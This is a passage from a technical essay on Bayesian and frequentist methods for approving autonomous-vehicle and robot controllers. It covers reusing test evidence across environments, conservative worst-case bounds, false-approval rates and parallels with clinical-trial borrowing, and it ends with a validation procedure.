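The first 50 clean runs help because they make it unlikely that both versions are bad. After that, further clean runs favour the third point, at which the old version is perfect and the new one is not. Zhao and colleagues call this the "too good to be true" stage. Even at its best, the old record supports the new version less than the same 80% belief would if the assessor held it directly about the new version, in which case 38 clean runs would be enough.

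The result is very sensitive to φ. Suppose a vehicle has driven 69 million fatality-free miles in one city, enough to approve it there. If the assessor is certain that a second city is no more dangerous, the vehicle needs no miles in the second city. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million, and at 80% about 170 million. The last figure is more than twice what the first city required, even though the second is probably no more dangerous, because the assessor had a strong direct belief about the vehicle's safety in the first city and only a comparison for the second.

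### Two meanings of "no worse"

Salako and colleagues list several kinds of evidence that a change has done no harm. Developers may have replaced a system using better methods, fixed known faults, or added an independent safety monitor. Testers may have deliberately made the old conditions harder than real use. Any of these could lead an assessor to say "I am 90% sure that B is no worse than A", but they don't all justify the same mathematical belief.

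Better development methods support a claim about types of system, for example that a randomly chosen new-style system will be no worse than a randomly chosen old-style one nine times out of ten. But if the old system proves exceptionally good, the new one is less likely to match it. A safety monitor supports a stronger claim. If the monitor never causes failures, the new system fails only in cases where the old one failed, so it is no worse however good the old one was.

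Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, call the stronger claim unconditional improvement. It says that for every possible failure probability of A, B is no worse with probability φ. Under this belief the effect in the table disappears. As clean runs in A increase without limit, the worst-case odds that B is acceptable approach

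φ/(1 − φ) × [(1 − ε)/(1 − *b*)]^*n*_B,

where *n*_B is the number of clean runs in B. This result also assumes that the assessor has confidence *q* in the engineering goal for B as well as for A. In the controller example, 19 clean runs of the new version are enough after a very long clean record of the old one. With no runs of the new version, the bound can't pass 0.9, the assessor's confidence in the improvement.

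Retraining usually justifies only the weaker claim. Suppose a developer's records show that nine of the last ten retrainings did no harm. That frequency describes ordinary versions, and it may be too optimistic for a version with an exceptionally good record, because retraining has more room to make it worse. Adding an independent monitor around the policy comes closer to justifying the stronger claim, although the monitor can still intervene wrongly.

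Companies testing autonomous vehicles often report disengagements, occasions when a human driver takes over. Disengagements tend to become less frequent as the software develops, but Zhao and colleagues give two reasons not to treat this trend as proof of safety either. First, the number of disengagements depends on how alert and trusting the driver is, so it can fall because drivers have become complacent. Second, a trend that is downward overall can include updates that made the vehicle worse. The approver has to judge the latest update, and that update's effect won't appear in the trend until new failures occur.

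### Winter evidence for summer driving

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, published the most recent version of the argument in August. Their example is one unchanged vehicle in one city. Environment A is autumn and winter, and environment B is spring and summer. A run is one driving scenario, and all the runs are clean. The assessor states three beliefs:

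1. With probability 0.8, the failure probability in A is at most 0.0001.
2. With probability 0.8, the failure probability in B is at most 0.0001.
3. With probability 0.9, the failure probability in B is no higher than in A.

The claim to support is that the failure probability in B is at most 0.001. The theorem's bound is the lowest posterior probability of this claim among all joint priors that satisfy the three beliefs. Every clean run in A counts in full when updating the prior, unlike in drug trials that use fixed discount weights. Only the third belief limits what can be inferred about B from those runs.

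The paper supports the value of 0.9 by noting that adverse scenarios make up 14% of driving in A and 9% in B. These percentages suggest a likely direction but don't establish the value. A vehicle that performs well in rain but poorly in low sun could perform worse in summer despite encountering fewer adverse scenarios.

The paper describes its bound as guaranteed to hold for every prior consistent with the stated beliefs. With 200 clean runs in B, the reported bound rises from 0.844 with no runs in A to about 0.899 with 1,000 runs in A, and then levels off. With 500 clean runs in A and none in B, the reported bound is above 0.80. The paper also reports that 1,000 runs in A can replace about 120 in B.

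### A prior that falls below the reported bound

One admissible prior that gives a lower result is enough to disprove a lower bound. The following prior has four points.

| Prior probability | Failure probability in A | Failure probability in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0 | just above 0.001 |
| 0.1 | just above 0.001 | the same as in A |

It satisfies all three beliefs. The failure probability in A is at most 0.0001 in the first and third rows, which have a total probability of 0.8. The failure probability in B is at most 0.0001 in the first two rows, which also have a total probability of 0.8. B is no worse than A in every row except the third, and the remaining rows have a total probability of 0.9.

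After at least one clean run in A, the second row is impossible. With *n*_A clean runs in A and *n*_B in B, the probability that B meets its target is *G*/(*G* + *H*), where

*G* = 0.7 × 0.9999^(*n*_A + *n*_B)

*H* = 0.1 × 0.999^*n*_B + 0.1 × 0.999^(*n*_A + *n*_B).

| Clean runs in A, with 200 in B | Bound in the paper | Result from the four-point prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.844 | 0.827 |
| 1 | none | 0.807 |
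| 1,000 | 0.899 | 0.847 |
| 2,200 | none | 0.858 |
| 20,000 | none | 0.53 |

The reported values of 0.844 and 0.899 are therefore too high to be lower bounds under the stated beliefs. In the first case there are no runs in A, so only the belief about B matters, and the one-environment formula of Zhao and colleagues also gives 0.827.

This prior is the worst admissible one to within a tiny gap, which arises because it puts B's misses just above the target. B can miss its target with probability at most 0.2, and the prior uses all of that probability. At most 0.1 of that probability can go with a better A, and the prior makes that A perfect. The true worst-case gain from 1,000 runs in A is therefore about 0.02, not the reported 0.055.

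With no runs in B, one clean run in A lowers the bound from 0.80 to 0.778. About 380 clean runs in A bring it back to 0.80. With 500, the bound is 0.806, so the paper is right that it exceeds 0.80, but only slightly. Beyond roughly 5,600 clean runs in A, an assessor would again get a higher bound by ignoring A, and the bound eventually falls to zero instead of levelling off.

The reported equivalence of 1,000 runs in A to 120 in B is cautious by the four-point calculation, which makes 1,000 clean runs in A equivalent to about 163 in B. But it is inconsistent with the reported confidences, because by the one-environment formula, raising the bound from 0.844 to 0.899 would take about 550 more runs in B.

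The paper omits the proof of its theorem and cites three earlier papers for similar proofs. One of these, by Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues (2022), describes the same drop after the first clean run, later peak and eventual fall to zero for this kind of belief. Salako, Strigini and Zhao published the proofs of the 2021 results separately in *Proofs of Conservative Confidence Bounds on PFD, Using Claims of Improved Reliability* (2021). The definition of the bound in the 2026 theorem is sound, so the error appears to lie in its solution or in the numerical example. Approvers should not rely on the reported confidences until a correction or a full proof appears.

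Unconditional improvement would match the rising curve better. With φ = 0.9 and 200 clean runs in B, its limit is 0.915. However, it could not explain the starting value of 0.844, because beliefs about the relation between A and B make no difference without runs in A.

### What the failure log leaves out

Even a correctly calculated bound depends on how much detail the test records contain. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study a monitor that either allows or overrides a vehicle's planned action. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger, but some logs record only that it failed.

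The assessor is 90% confident beforehand that the monitor's total failure probability is at most about one in nine billion, and wants 95% confidence in a looser limit. While there are no failures, the missing detail makes no difference. After one failure, the assessor needs more clean decisions to regain the lost confidence, and the number depends on what the log and the stated beliefs include:

- If the log doesn't record the type of failure, the number is finite and eventually levels off as the earlier clean record grows.
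- If it does, and the assessor has stated a lower limit for each type, the number can be about a thousand times larger. After a clean record of around 900 billion decisions, it is about 10 trillion.
- If it does, but the assessor has stated a lower limit only for the total, no number of clean decisions is enough.

The last result holds because the assessor has limited only total failures, which allows a prior in which every acceptable monitor fails only through false alarms. Under that prior, an acceptable monitor never misses a danger, so one missed danger puts all the posterior weight on unacceptable monitors. If the log doesn't record failure types, the assessor can't see this possibility and calculates a higher probability that the monitor is acceptable, which still looks conservative.

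Salako and Muhammad conclude that the guarantee holds only for the evidence and statistical model that the assessor used. If the failure types were not recorded, it is safest to calculate the bound for every possible combination of types and use the lowest. Testers of a landing controller can avoid this problem by recording whether each failure was a hard touchdown, a missed landing pad or something else.

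The model also assumes independent runs. In a variant where one outcome can affect the next, the bound first rises with a clean record, then falls towards zero, because a long clean streak may only mean that conditions stayed easy. Work on this assumption, including *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), found that even small departures from independence can matter a great deal. Without an added belief about change, such as "B is no worse than A", the results apply only between major software updates or changes of environment.

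### Can a worst case be too implausible?

The four-point prior assigns a 10% probability to the vehicle failing every winter run but only one in 10,000 summer runs. No engineer believes that, so letting this prior determine an approval may seem unreasonable.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, answer that only the stated beliefs represent the assessor's view, and that the worst prior is merely one those beliefs do not exclude. An assessor who finds this prior absurd should add a belief that excludes it, supported by evidence. As the assessor adds more detailed beliefs, the bound approaches the result of an ordinary Bayesian analysis with a complete prior.

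Suppose, in the winter example, that engineers can show the failure probability in A lies between 0.00001 and 0.01. Moving the two extreme values of A to these limits almost removes the drop after the first clean run. With 1,000 clean runs in A and 200 in B, the result rises only from 0.847 to 0.848. The objection holds for the strange behaviour at the start, but the gap between the reported bound and the true one does not depend on implausibly extreme values of A.

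Worst-case bounds can still require much more testing. Salako and Muhammad return to the reactor software of Littlewood and Wright and ask for a 99% probability that the next 46 demands all succeed. With a uniform prior, this requires 4,602 failure-free demands. They then keep only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure probability, and use the worst prior consistent with them. This raises the requirement to 46,861. The tenfold increase comes entirely from dropping the uniform prior's assumptions about how probability is spread within each range. The worst case is rather severe, though, because one range covers every failure probability above one in 10,000. An assessor who could justify narrower ranges would need fewer demands.

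The worst prior also depends on the claim. Zhao and colleagues show that the worst prior for a limit on the failure probability can be too optimistic for the expected failure probability, and vice versa. An approver who needs both figures has to do two calculations.

A hierarchical model is more useful when there are many comparable groups, since the bounds here don't use how much those groups differ. HIP-LLM falls between the two approaches because it uses a set of priors, but each prior still assumes the same form of population. With only one old version and one new one, the approver has to judge the effect of the change under either approach, and stating a value of φ at least makes that judgement easy to challenge. It is worth challenging because the bound depends on it. If the assessor in the winter example were 80% sure instead of 90% that summer is no worse, the bound with 200 clean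 summer runs and 1,000 clean winter runs would be 0.76, lower than the 0.827 from the summer runs alone.

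## How often a pooled rule approves wrongly

At a threshold of 0.95, the posterior probability of a false approval is at most 5% for a single controller, given its results and the prior. An approver who uses the same rule for many controllers also needs the long-run false-approval rate, which is how often the rule approves a controller whose true reliability is, say, 94%. In drug trials, this corresponds to the type I error rate, the chance of declaring an ineffective drug effective.

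Wrong approvals can be measured as the share of approved controllers that are bad, or as the share of bad controllers that are approved. Borrowing evidence across controllers and environments can leave the first rate at a nominal 5% while making the second several times larger.

### Long-run rates in Example B

To show 95% reliability, the new variant in Example B needs 58 clean runs on its own, or 32 with a power prior that gives its siblings' runs a weight of 0.1. A variant with a true reliability of 94% has a 2.8% chance (0.94⁵⁸) of completing 58 clean runs and about a 14% chance (0.94³²) of completing 32. The table gives the same calculation for the other methods, assuming that the approver accepts only a clean record.

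| Method | Clean runs needed | Approved if true reliability is 90% | If 94% | If 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own runs only | 58 | 0.2% | 2.8% | 56% |
| Equal mixture, siblings' runs at weight 0.1 | 36 | 2.3% | 11% | 70% |
| Power prior, weight 0.1 | 32 | 3.4% | 14% | 72% |
| Partial pooling, τ = 1 | about 12 | 28% | 48% | 89% |
| Equal mixture, siblings' runs in full | 11 | 31% | 51% | 90% |
| Complete pooling | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

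The power prior raises a good variant's chance of approval from 56% to 72%. It raises a 94% variant's chance fivefold and a 90% variant's chance about fifteenfold, though the 90% variant's chance starts very low.

### Why strict control removes the gain

An approver might hope to keep the higher approval rate for good variants and tune the method until bad ones pass no more often than before. Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth (2019), in *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials*, prove that this is impossible under two common conditions. The argument has four steps:

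1. The old results are already known when the new test begins, so they are fixed numbers.
2. Any borrowing method, however complicated, therefore reduces to a list of new results that lead to approval.
3. For a fixed number of independent runs and a single required success rate, the best list has the form "approve if there are at most *c* failures". No other list with the same limit on false approvals approves good controllers more often. Statisticians call this a uniformly most powerful test.
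4. The rule without borrowing already has this form.

Borrowing can therefore only change *c* or the number of runs, and an approver could make the same change without any old data. In Example B, an approver using a uniform prior could accept 32 clean runs by lowering the threshold from 0.95 to about 0.81, and the long-run rates would then be identical to those of the power prior. The power prior matches the original false-approval rate only if its threshold rises to 0.985, and the variant then needs 58 clean runs again.

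Kopp-Schneider and colleagues illustrate the proof with a planned trial of a drug in 40 children. In adults, 12 of 40 have responded to the drug. The trial should succeed only if the true response rate in children is above 20%. The 16% and the last column below come from the binomial distribution.

| Method, at a threshold of 0.95 | Responders needed | False-positive rate if the true rate is 20% | Chance of success if the true rate is 30% |
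|---|---|---|---|
| No borrowing | 13 | 4.3% | 42% |
| Power prior with weight 0.5, or hierarchical model | 12 | 8.8% | 56% |
| Equal mixture, or power prior with estimated weight | 11 | 16% | 69% |

The paper states that the mixture needs 12 responders, but the posterior probability it reports for 11 is 0.957, which already passes. Raising each method's threshold to between 0.97 and 0.99 brings the requirement back to 13 responders and removes the gain.

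The proof also applies to data-dependent discounting, which borrows less when the results conflict. The amount borrowed is a function of the new results, so step 2 still holds. This kind of discounting can even do worse. In a deliberately extreme example, the analyst borrows from a larger adult trial only when the response rates match exactly. Controlling the error rate then produces a rule that accepts 12 responders, rejects 13, 14 and 15, and accepts 16 or more.

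The proof doesn't cover the case where the old results are also random and come from the same distribution as the new ones. In that case, a pooled test could gain power without extra false positives. The best-list property in step 3 also requires a fixed number of runs, so the proof doesn't directly cover rules that stop early.

### The Bayesian reply

Kopp-Schneider and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants the benefits of borrowing has to give up strict control of false positives. They think the decision to borrow should depend on whether the old evidence deserves trust, and do not conclude that people should stop borrowing. A controller has only one true reliability. If its siblings are a good guide to that reliability, borrowing makes the decision more likely to be right, and the error rate calculated for a true reliability of 94% does not apply.

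*Assessing efficacy in important subgroups in confirmatory trials* quotes a similar defence from Campbell, who has written about the FDA's view of Bayesian trials. Campbell argues that if earlier data make it unlikely that a drug is useless, the error rate calculated by assuming it is useless will naturally be higher, and controlling that rate very strictly makes less sense. *Bayesian methods*, a paper on the planned analysis of a sepsis trial called Tigris, openly accepts the higher rate as a consequence of using an earlier trial.

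This reply holds when the prior is sound. But for a retrained controller, the relevance of the siblings' runs is in doubt, and the long-run rate measures how much protection remains if those runs are irrelevant.

An approver can also compromise by capping the false-positive rate. *Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs* proposes using the borrowed evidence in full until that rate would exceed a preset cap. Suppose that in Example B, a variant just under the 95% requirement may pass at most 10% of the time. A variant then needs 45 clean runs, since 0.95⁴⁵ is 0.099. Borrowing saves 13 runs instead of 26, and a 94% variant passes about 6% of the time.

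### The FDA's two ways of judging error rates

The FDA's draft guidance allows both positions. Under the first, the company calibrates its threshold to keep the type I error rate below a limit, usually 2.5%. The FDA considers this suitable when the prior contains little outside information and the company uses Bayesian methods for another reason, such as changing the trial design midway. For a controller with a true success rate just under 95%, a 2.5% limit would require 72 clean runs, regardless of how the other controllers performed.

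The second approach is for trials that borrow information, and the company and the FDA must agree to it. The company interprets the posterior probability directly and calculates error rates by averaging over plausible true values. It uses an analysis prior in the final analysis and a design prior to generate the true values in simulations. One result is the probability of a correct decision, meaning the share of approvals that are right. The FDA wants companies to try several design priors, including pessimistic ones.

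A simple design prior for Example B assumes that some of the developer's variants have a reliability of 94% and the rest 99%.

| Share of variants at 94% | False approvals among all approvals, 58-run rule | Same, 32-run rule with borrowing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| 50% | 4.7% | 16% |

The 58-run rule keeps false approvals below 5% of all approvals if at most about half of the variants are bad. The 32-run rule does so only if at most about a fifth are bad. A developer could reasonably argue for the 32-run rule, but would need a good record of retraining to support the argument.

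The FDA advises against using the type I error rate to measure how much a prior borrows, for two reasons. The rate is calculated assuming no effect, while the prior assumes there is one. Data-dependent methods also borrow less when results look poor, which limits the damage. This second reason is weaker for controllers, because a short test rarely reveals a conflict. The equal mixture approves a 94% variant about half the time.

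Ji reports a stronger objection from the statistician Frank Harrell, who argues that tying Bayesian decisions to long-run error rates causes confusion, because decision-makers need the probability that this particular conclusion is right. An approver can still calculate both the error rate and that probability. If the two differ sharply, the decision depends heavily on the prior.

### A better average can be worse for one member

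Pooling usually reduces the total error across a family but can increase the error for an unusual member, as it did for the baseball player Roberto Clemente.

Suppose that, in the earlier example of ten cities, a controller makes 30 runs in each city, never fails in the nine dry ones, and has a true reliability of 90% in the icy one. Without pooling, 30 runs are too few for any city to pass. With the pooled Beta population of Example A, all nine dry cities pass, and the icy city passes if it has at least 29 successes, which happens 18% of the time. Pooling therefore reduces the average number of wrong decisions from nine to 0.18, but the errors change from holding back good cities to approving the icy one. If the true reliability on ice were 94%, the icy city would be wrongly approved 46% of the time.

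Efron and Morris proposed "limited translation" estimators in the early 1970s to limit this kind of harm. These shrink each estimate as usual but never move it more than a set distance from its unpooled value. Clemente's early batting average of 0.400 had a standard error of about 0.073, so a limit of one standard error would have stopped his estimate at 0.327 instead of 0.29, closer to the 0.346 he went on to bat. Most other players were close to the average and would not have reached the limit, so most of the benefit of pooling would have remained.

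The limit protects a group only if the group has enough runs of its own. If the icy city has 28 successes in 30 runs, pooling moves its estimate from 93.3% to about 96%. That shift of about 2.7 points is well under the standard error of 4.6 points, so the limit would not apply, and the pooled approval probability would still be about 0.75.

### Cancer trials in which one group differs

Researchers have studied this problem most thoroughly in cancer trials that test one drug on several types of tumour. Thall, Wathen and colleagues (2003), in *Hierarchical Bayesian approaches to phase II trials in diseases with multiple subtypes*, proposed a hierarchical model for such trials, including one of imatinib for sarcoma. Berry, Broglio and colleagues (2013), in *Bayesian hierarchical modeling of patient subpopulations*, compared a hierarchical design with separate trials in four groups of patients.

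The same year, Freidlin and Korn found in simulations that the hierarchical model did not work well, because the outcomes contained too little information to show whether borrowing was appropriate (abstract on cancer.fr). The problem affected trials with ten or fewer subgroups, which is also a realistic number of environments for a controller. They suggested that simple pooling may be useful when there is a strong reason to expect similar effects in every subgroup. That reason would come from biology, not from an estimate of how much the effects vary.

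*Bayesian Methods for the Analysis of Early-Phase Oncology Basket Trials* (2020) explains that the false positives arise when only some tumour types respond and the model pulls the others too far toward the common mean. This is a practical concern because, in the MyPathway study, the response to one pair of drugs differed greatly between tumour types with the same molecular feature.

*IBIS*, a paper on trials of targeted drug combinations, uses simulations to measure how often a method declares a treatment effective in at least one subgroup that does not benefit. When no subgroup benefited, this happened in about 10% of trials with both the hierarchical model and separate analyses. When every subgroup benefited, the hierarchical model identified all of them in every trial, while separate analyses did so in 61%. The table shows four scenarios in which only some subgroups benefited.

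| Scenario | False positives, hierarchical | False positives, separate | All effective subgroups found, hierarchical | All effective subgroups found, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31% | 9% | 60% | 64% |
| 4 | 77% | 1% | 99.8% | 37% |
| 5 | 64% | 7% | 98% | 62% |
| 6 | 70% | 3% | 99% | 38% |

In scenario 3, the hierarchical model did worse on both measures. Stricter calibration helped only a little. In a second set of simulations, calibrated to a 5% false-positive rate when nobody benefited, the hierarchical model's false-positive rates in these four scenarios still ranged from 18% to 68%.

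These results come from one hierarchical model with particular settings, and *IBIS* proposes a competing method, so they don't show how every model would perform. But *Robust Bayesian hierarchical models for basket trials* found a similar pattern in more recent simulations. Error rates were small and similar across methods when no group benefited, but differed noticeably in mixed cases. Testing an approval rule only on families in which every controller is bad would therefore miss its main weakness.

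*Practical basket design for binary outcomes with control of family-wise error rate* points out that when groups share evidence, there is no single false-positive rate, because each group's rate also depends on the results in the others. A 94% variant is more likely to pass if the other variants have done well.

### Approving the best of many variants

Developers rarely submit a variant at random. Suppose a developer trains 20 variants, all with a true reliability of 94%, and submits any that completes the required number of clean runs. The chance that at least one passes is 43% under the 58-run rule and 95% under the 32-run rule. If all 20 have a true reliability of 90%, the chances fall to 4% and 50%.

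One solution is to lower the permitted false-approval rate for each variant. If all 20 are just under the requirement, a rate of 0.25% each keeps the overall rate at 5%, but each variant then needs 117 clean runs to be approved. Even a variant that succeeds on 99% of runs would complete 117 clean runs only 31% of the time.

It often takes fewer resources to have the developer choose a variant on one set of runs and the approver judge it only on new ones. A variant with a 94% success rate then passes the 58-run rule 2.8% of the time, however lucky it was in the first set. Repeated submissions weaken this protection. If all of a developer's variants succeed 94% of the time, one would pass after about 36 submissions on average, or about seven under the 32-run rule. The approver therefore needs to know how many variants have already failed.

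Pooling can also account for the luck of the best-performing variant, as it did for PPO-10M in Example A. If one of the 20 variants succeeds in all 58 of its runs and the other 19 fail in 6% of theirs, complete pooling gives the best variant an approval probability of about 0.13, compared with 0.95 from its own runs alone. A hierarchical model that finds little variation between variants would give a similar result. Pooling can make this correction only if the developer reports the results of all 20 variants.

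### Checking after every run

The rates in the first table assume one chance to pass, with no failures. Jiang and Yang's rule gives a controller more chances, because the approver recalculates the approval probability after every run up to 100. A controller that fails once in its first 58 runs can still pass at run 92. With the power prior, one failure raises the requirement from 32 runs to 65, and two failures raise it to 95.

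| True reliability | Own runs, clean record only | Own runs, checked up to run 100 | Power prior, clean record only | Power prior, checked up to run 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 3.4% | 3.9% |
| 94% | 2.8% | 4.0% | 14% | 19% |
| Just under 95% | 5.1% | 7.8% | 19% | 29% |
| 99% | 56% | 79% | 72% | 95% |

The extra chances to pass help good controllers a great deal, but they also let more bad ones through. Raising the maximum from 100 runs to 152 without borrowing would increase the wrong approval rate for a controller just under the 95% line from 7.8% to 11%. A controller exactly on the line would eventually pass if the approver tested it without limit and never rejected it.

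If the prior correctly describes the controllers that come up for approval, at most 5% of those approved at a posterior probability threshold of 0.95 are bad, however often the approver looks. Ji lists this as one of the main differences between Bayesian and frequentist statistics, since frequentist trials have to adjust for each look. The FDA asks companies to set the criterion for every planned look in advance. It also warns that results from an early look are more sensitive to the prior because there is so little new data.

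An approver who wants to limit the long-run rate of wrong approvals can raise the threshold. At 0.97, with no borrowing and a maximum of 100 runs, a controller needs 68 clean runs to pass. A controller that has failed once cannot pass, because it would need 104 runs in total. A controller whose true success rate is just under 95% is then approved 3.1% of the time.

### A validation procedure

An approver can find most of these problems before deciding whether to approve a real controller. The following procedure combines the checks above with those the FDA asks drug companies to do.

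1. **Fix the rule in advance.** Before testing the target controller, the approver writes down the reliability requirement, the groups, the priors, any discount, the approval threshold, the times of the checks and the maximum number of runs. The plan also says which old runs count and how many variants the developer has tried.

2. **Require a minimum number of runs on the target.** The minimum can come from the false-approval rate that the approver will tolerate. To keep the chance of approving a 90% controller below 10%, the rule must require at least 22 clean runs, since 0.9²² is 0.098. For a 94% controller the minimum is 38. These minimums apply whatever the siblings' record suggests, and the approver must check separately any route to approval that permits failures.

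3. **Simulate the rule with systematic differences.** When the old results are fixed, the approver can list every set of new results that leads to approval, as Kopp-Schneider (2025), in *Frequentist type I error rate and power*, recommended at a European Medicines Agency workshop. The binomial distribution then gives the exact approval rate for each true reliability. When several groups are under test together, the approver has to simulate whole families of controllers. The simulations should include families with one bad member, families with two clusters, and tests that are all easier than deployment. With 10,000 simulated families, the standard error of a 5% rate is about 0.2 percentage points. Kopp-Schneider, Wiesenfarth and colleagues (2023), in *Simulating and reporting frequentist operating characteristics of clinical trials*, deal with how to run and report this kind of study.

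4. **Leave out each environment in turn and predict it.** The approver fits the model to the other environments, predicts the number of successes in the missing one, and compares the prediction with the actual result. If the icy city is left out and the other nine have no failures in 270 runs, complete pooling gives two or more failures in its 30 runs a probability of only 1%. The two failures that occurred are a clear warning that the cities are not alike.

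5. **Report the result with and without borrowing.** Besides results under different degrees of borrowing, the FDA asks for a comparison of the design's error rates with those of simpler designs. After 32 clean runs in Example B, the report would give an approval probability of 0.95 with the siblings and about 0.82 without them. It would also state that a 94% variant passes 14% of the time under the pooled rule and 2.8% of the time under the rule without borrowing.

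Step 3 matters most when all the tests are in simulation. Suppose the simulator adds 1.0 to a controller's log-odds of success, about the average shift for the five robot systems that Hickok tested. A controller that succeeds 94% of the time in deployment then succeeds in 97.7% of its simulated runs. It passes the 58-run rule 26% of the time instead of 2.8%, and the 32-run rule 48% of the time instead of 14%. If the simulations left out this scenario, the reported error rates would be far too low.

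Step 4 cannot reveal such a shift, because every left-out simulator has the same error as the others. The approver should leave out any real test sites too, and predict their results from simulation alone. The check is also weak when there are few environments. With five, intervals that actually contain the result 70% of the time will contain all five results 17% of the time, so an approver who expects 90% coverage could easily miss the problem.
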